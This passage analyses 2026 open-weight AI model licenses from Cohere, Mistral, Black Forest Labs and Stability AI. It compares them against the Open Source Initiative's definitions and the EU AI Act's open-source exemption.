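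Cohere (2026) explains the choice by citing "sovereignty", meaning that a government or company controls its own data and models. It aimed Command A+ at public bodies and regulated industries, which can run the model on machines with no outside connection, and promised them "no licensing restrictions". A hospital group could realistically host the model because it can run on just two Nvidia H100 processors, while Large 4 would be much harder to host.

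Black Forest Labs has kept more control. When it released FLUX.2 [klein] in January 2026, it allowed free commercial use of only the smaller version. It also removed "[dev]" from the name of its noncommercial license so that the license could cover the larger version, but made no material changes to the license, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]*.

FLUX 3 Image Klein, which falls between those two versions in size, came out in October under a new FLUX Kommunity License. Black Forest Labs sells commercial licenses for the model, through standard plans or custom terms, so some business uses evidently still require payment. The company promotes Klein as a model that teams with strict rules about their data can "evaluate and adapt" on their own machines.

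Black Forest Labs also sells access to weights that it doesn't publish. In *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), the company offers businesses FLUX weights to fine-tune on their own data, with help from its engineers. A retailer could start with Klein, find that the approach works, and then license a stronger model that its competitors can't download. Klein would then have led to a sale, even if the retailer never paid for Klein itself.

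### Competition, sovereignty and services

Some observers link these changes to Chinese competition. A company has little reason to pay for a license when it can download a stronger model for free. VentureBeat notes that Command A+ trails recent models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax at agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task largely on its own. Cornelißen reports that Large 4 scored 26 points on a general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 each scored 32.

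That reasoning is sound, but it explains only part of what happened. If competition alone determined license terms, Mistral probably wouldn't have moved from Apache 2.0 for Large 3 to a stricter license for Large 4 in less than a year. Some Chinese developers also attach conditions. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, requires a separate agreement once a group's revenue reaches $20 million. Competition probably helps explain why ordinary businesses can use Command A+ and Large 4 for free, but not why Cohere also lets hosts use its model for free while Mistral doesn't.

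The companies prefer to talk about demand for self-hosting. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* presents the model as a foundation for "Sovereign AI" and quotes Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, praising its support for clients with strict rules on where data may be kept. Mistral chose the testimonial, so it is weak evidence of how large that demand is, but firms like Alder that handle medical details do need self-hosting.

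Still, customers can self-host a model under a paid license, such as Black Forest Labs'. A permissive license adds independence from the developer. Black Forest Labs' commercial terms allow it to tell a customer to delete a model the customer is still paying for. A national health service that had built its records system around a model could not accept that risk, and Apache 2.0 removes it.

Sovereignty is therefore a convincing reason for Cohere's choice, but it fits Mistral's Large 4 less well. A ministry with the hardware may run that model for free, but a European cloud provider needs a license from Mistral to host it for ministries.

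Selling services may matter more to these companies than the talk of sovereignty suggests. Cohere mentions North, its platform for businesses, in its announcement of Command A+, and an organization that adopts the free model may later want a platform to run it on. Black Forest Labs offers its engineers' time along with its weights. JLouisBiz urged Stability AI to do something similar, and a developer could earn money this way even if courts decided that nobody owns weights.

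The drawback is that helping each additional customer fine-tune a model takes weeks of expensive engineering work, whereas selling another license costs the developer almost nothing. Whether that work can pay for training the next model depends on profit margins that outsiders can't see. At Black Forest Labs, investors are covering at least part of the costs for now.

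## Do these releases count as open?

People arguing about whether a model is open often confuse what the license allows with how much the developer has published about how it made the model. Neither determines the other, so a developer can describe its training data in detail and still forbid some uses of the weights.

Mistral Large 3 has a permissive license, Apache 2.0, but Mistral has disclosed little about how it made the model. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry found no information about the data used in pretraining, the long first stage of training. The BigScience research project disclosed more about its language model, BLOOM, but gave it a more restrictive license. In 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, had volunteers test existing models against its new definition of open source AI. According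 to the initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, BLOOM would probably pass if its legal terms changed. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, passed.

| Model | License allows any use | Enough published about data and training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Yes | Yes |
| BLOOM | No | Probably |
| Mistral Large 3 | Yes | No |
| Command A | No | No |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | No | No |

The volunteers' results are not certifications, and the Open Source Initiative does not review individual models. For the last two rows, Command A and FLUX, the European Open Source AI Index reports no list of data sources and no training code.

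On the day Mistral released Large 3, Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the index, accused the company of "open-washing" by blurring the difference between open-weight and open source. Liesenfeld argued that nobody can truly evaluate the model's performance or test its legal compliance without documented data. This claim is a little too strong, because anyone with the hardware can run the model on test questions. But outsiders can't tell whether Mistral trained it on those questions, so a high score is harder to trust.

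Liesenfeld also thinks Mistral draws attention away from smaller projects that publish more, such as the Swiss model Apertus, and finds the company's secrecy jarring because it had recently signed a letter supporting open data.

The index mainly measures disclosure, and only one of its 14 criteria concerns licenses. A list of models beside Liesenfeld's article, apparently ordered from most to least open, puts Large 3 below Meta's Llama 3.1, even though Llama's license is much more restrictive. Command A is third from the bottom. A startup choosing a model to sell would probably care more about the license and prefer Large 3 to Llama. Parts of the Large 3 entry rest on pages about the much older Mistral 7B, so its details are less reliable than its main finding.

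### The Open Source Initiative's rules

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives ten criteria for software licenses. Point 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group. Point 6 forbids restrictions on using the program in any "field of endeavor", and point 7 requires that everyone who receives the program get the same rights without an additional license.

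A noncommercial clause breaks point 6 of the Open Source Definition, which bars licenses from restricting particular uses, such as business use. The stated aim is to prevent "license traps" that keep commercial users out.

A revenue threshold allows free commercial use only by businesses that earn less than a set amount. Under Stability AI's license, a small bakery can use a model to illustrate its menus for free, but a large chain can't, which breaks point 5 of the Open Source Definition. The chain also needs an additional license, which point 7 rules out.

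Raising the threshold at which users need a commercial license doesn't make a release open source. Meta's Llama 2 license required a special license only for services with more than 700 million monthly users, a limit that very few companies could reach. The Open Source Initiative still found, in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, that restricting commercial use for some users broke points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition. Devstral 2's revenue limit fails the definition for the same reason.

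Mistral Large 4's license, which restricts hosting, comes closer to meeting the Open Source Definition because most companies can use the model commercially for free. But selling access to a model is also a field of endeavor, and companies that do it need Mistral's permission. The Open Source Initiative objected to Meta calling Llama open source, not to Meta wanting to limit competitors' use of it.

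The GPL counts as open even though it burdens companies that ship closed products, because any such company can comply by publishing its code. But a company that hosts Mistral's model can meet Mistral's condition only if Mistral agrees.

Bans on particular uses are a separate problem. The Open Source Initiative also objected to Meta's acceptable use policy, and argued that even a duty to follow the law causes trouble when laws conflict or are unjust. By that standard, the FLUX license's ban on military use would disqualify it even if Black Forest Labs removed the noncommercial clause.

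The Open Source Initiative announced its definition of open source AI on October 28, 2024 (Brockmeier, 2024, *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*). The definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and to use it "without having to ask for permission". Noncommercial clauses, revenue thresholds and hosting restrictions all fail this test because each requires some users to ask for permission.

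The definition also requires the developer to publish:

- the weights.
- the complete code used to train and run the system.
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The same requirements apply to anything called "open source weights", so releasing a weights file under Apache 2.0 isn't enough to qualify. Cohere removed the legal obstacle by choosing that license for Command A+, but a license doesn't provide any information about training data.

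Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, calls the definition "terrible" because it lets developers keep some training data secret. Schneier considers training data the source code of a neural network. The Open Source Initiative rejects that comparison and argues that requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, because hospitals, for example, can't legally publish patient records. The definition still requires developers to describe in detail any data they can't share.

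Mitchell (2024), in *Open Source When We Say So*, objects that the Open Source Initiative has made its own approval part of what "open" means. That is a reasonable worry about who controls the term, but it does little to support calling noncommercial licenses open. The Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* rejects Llama 3's license under the older software rules alone, which would also exclude a noncommercial license.

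### What the companies call their models

Willison disliked Codestral's strict license but credited Mistral for consistently using "open-weights" in its marketing and not misusing "open source". Liesenfeld's complaint came a year and a half later, about a model with a far more generous license.

Cohere was also fairly plain about its terms. In *License*, a Hugging Face thread, a user pointed out that CC-BY-NC meant the model was not open source and asked for a license such as Apache. Cohere didn't dispute this and replied that it had released the weights so that researchers and developers could experiment and build, "but specifically for non-commercial purposes". It said it had based its terms on a Creative Commons license because people already knew those licenses and other models had used them. That doesn't explain why it wanted to exclude businesses. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Command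 A*, described a later Cohere model, released under the same license, as open-weight but "very much not open source".

In its 2024 announcement of the Community License and the $1 million threshold, Stability AI wrote that it was recommitting to its "core open source principles". These included being friendly to artists, aligned with research and clear about license terms. JLouisBiz replied that these might be good things but were not the principles of open source. JLouisBiz didn't mind the company keeping a proprietary license but objected to its use of the term "open source".

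JLouisBiz was right. Few readers would notice the difference between claiming open source principles and claiming an open source license, though Stability AI could answer that it had claimed only the principles.

Black Forest Labs tends to use the word "open" without a qualifier. *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026) is the company's published version of a speech its chief executive, Robin Rombach, gave to leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026. Rombach argued that sharing technology openly lets businesses build their own AI systems "rather than renting them from a handful of companies". That is true of the small FLUX.2 [klein], which has an Apache license. It is much less true of FLUX.2 [dev]. Using that model is a lot like renting, because a business needs a paid license and must delete the model when the license ends.

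### Openness by degrees

There is a good case for calling these releases partly open. A doctoral student studying how models fail can do far more with noncommercial weights than with a hosted service. She can examine the model's internal calculations, change them and see what happens. She can also repeat the experiment on the same model years later, even if the developer has stopped offering it.

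The Open Source Initiative describes open weights as a notable advance over fully proprietary models, but it means weights released under a license it approves. Amanda Brock, who leads the industry body OpenUK, accepted that Llama 2's license was not an approved one but still called the model "a significant release of Open Technology", according to Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source*.

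Another argument is that if a company can't afford to give a model away completely, researchers are better off with a noncommercial release than with none. Mistral made roughly this argument in 2024. The argument is hard to test because outsiders don't know what a company would have done without the paid license. Mistral Large 3 and Command A+ show that companies can sometimes release large models without charging for commercial rights, but not that they can always afford to.

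Marcus argues in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that open-weight models benefit from the good reputation of open source while offering few of its advantages. This criticism fits Stability AI's 2024 announcement well but fits Codestral poorly, since Mistral told people what they were getting.

The more serious reply is that other people can't freely build businesses on the work. The Open Source Initiative points out that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for, and cites Linux, an operating system whose core now runs in medical devices, airplanes and rockets. Under a noncommercial license, a company with an unexpected idea needs the developer's agreement to sell a product built on the model. The developer may refuse or want to sell the same product itself.

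Degrees of openness make more sense for disclosure than for permissions, because each extra document about the data or training helps somebody. But Alder, the insurance software firm, either may or may not sell its accident-report summarizer, and an excellent description of the training data wouldn't change that. The label "open-weight, noncommercial" is more useful to Alder than any score that averages disclosure and permissions.

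### What the label is worth under EU law

In the European Union, the label also has legal consequences. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on developers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. It exempts some open-source models from part of this work. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) explains that a developer who qualifies does not have to:

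- keep technical documentation ready for regulators.
- give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their products.
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based outside it.

The developer must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and summarize the training content, because publishing weights reveals little about copyright compliance or what the model was trained on. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

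To qualify, a license must let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission lists terms that disqualify a license, including noncommercial or research-only limits, thresholds based on the number of users, and a requirement to get a separate commercial license for specific uses. It also excludes models that developers "monetize", for example through dual licensing that makes academic use free but charges for commercial use.

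Mistral's research license, Cohere's CC-BY-NC and the FLUX noncommercial license therefore clearly do not count as open. Stability AI's threshold is based on revenue rather than users, but companies above it need a separate commercial license, so its license almost certainly doesn't count either. Mistral Large 4 almost certainly doesn't count, because those who host it also need a separate commercial license.

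The older software version of dual licensing would probably qualify for the exemption, because the Commission allows developers both to require that changes be shared on the same terms and to sell optional extras. A developer that followed JLouisBiz's advice to Stability AI could probably keep the exemption.

The Commission asks for less than the Open Source Initiative in two ways. It requires the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not the training code or a full description of the data. Mistral Large 3 can therefore qualify if it doesn't pose systemic risk, even though it doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's AI definition. The Commission also allows restrictions on dangerous uses if they are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users.

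If users must hand over personal data to get a model, the European Commission treats that as a form of payment unless the developer uses the data only for security. The developer of an Apache-licensed model could therefore lose the EU AI Act's open-source exemption by requiring a contact form like the one for FLUX.1 [dev].

A company that loses the exemption can still release its models, but it has more paperwork to do. Cohere and Stability AI, which are based outside the EU, would also have to appoint a representative. These requirements are probably a modest expense for companies that already sell to banks and governments, and they seem unlikely to determine which license those companies choose. Wrongly claiming the exemption is a bigger risk, because fines for breaking these rules can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

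Oddly, the rule requires the developer to give Alder documentation for building a noncommercial model into its product, but not for an exempt Apache model. With the Apache model, Alder has to rely on whatever the developer has made public.

A separate exemption covers complete AI systems, such as an app built around a model, but it won't help most generative products. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law with the latest changes marked, shows that the exemption excludes systems covered by Article 50, which includes the labeling rules for AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

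The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding. They describe how the Commission interprets the Act and will enforce it, but a court could still read the exemption differently.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to delay rules for high-risk systems. The changes did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Another law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), describes the open-source exemption as still in place.

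The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, such as Codestral, have until August 2027 to comply. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office expects to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers when those don't work. A developer that has misjudged whether its license counts as open will therefore probably get a chance to produce the missing documents before it faces a fine.
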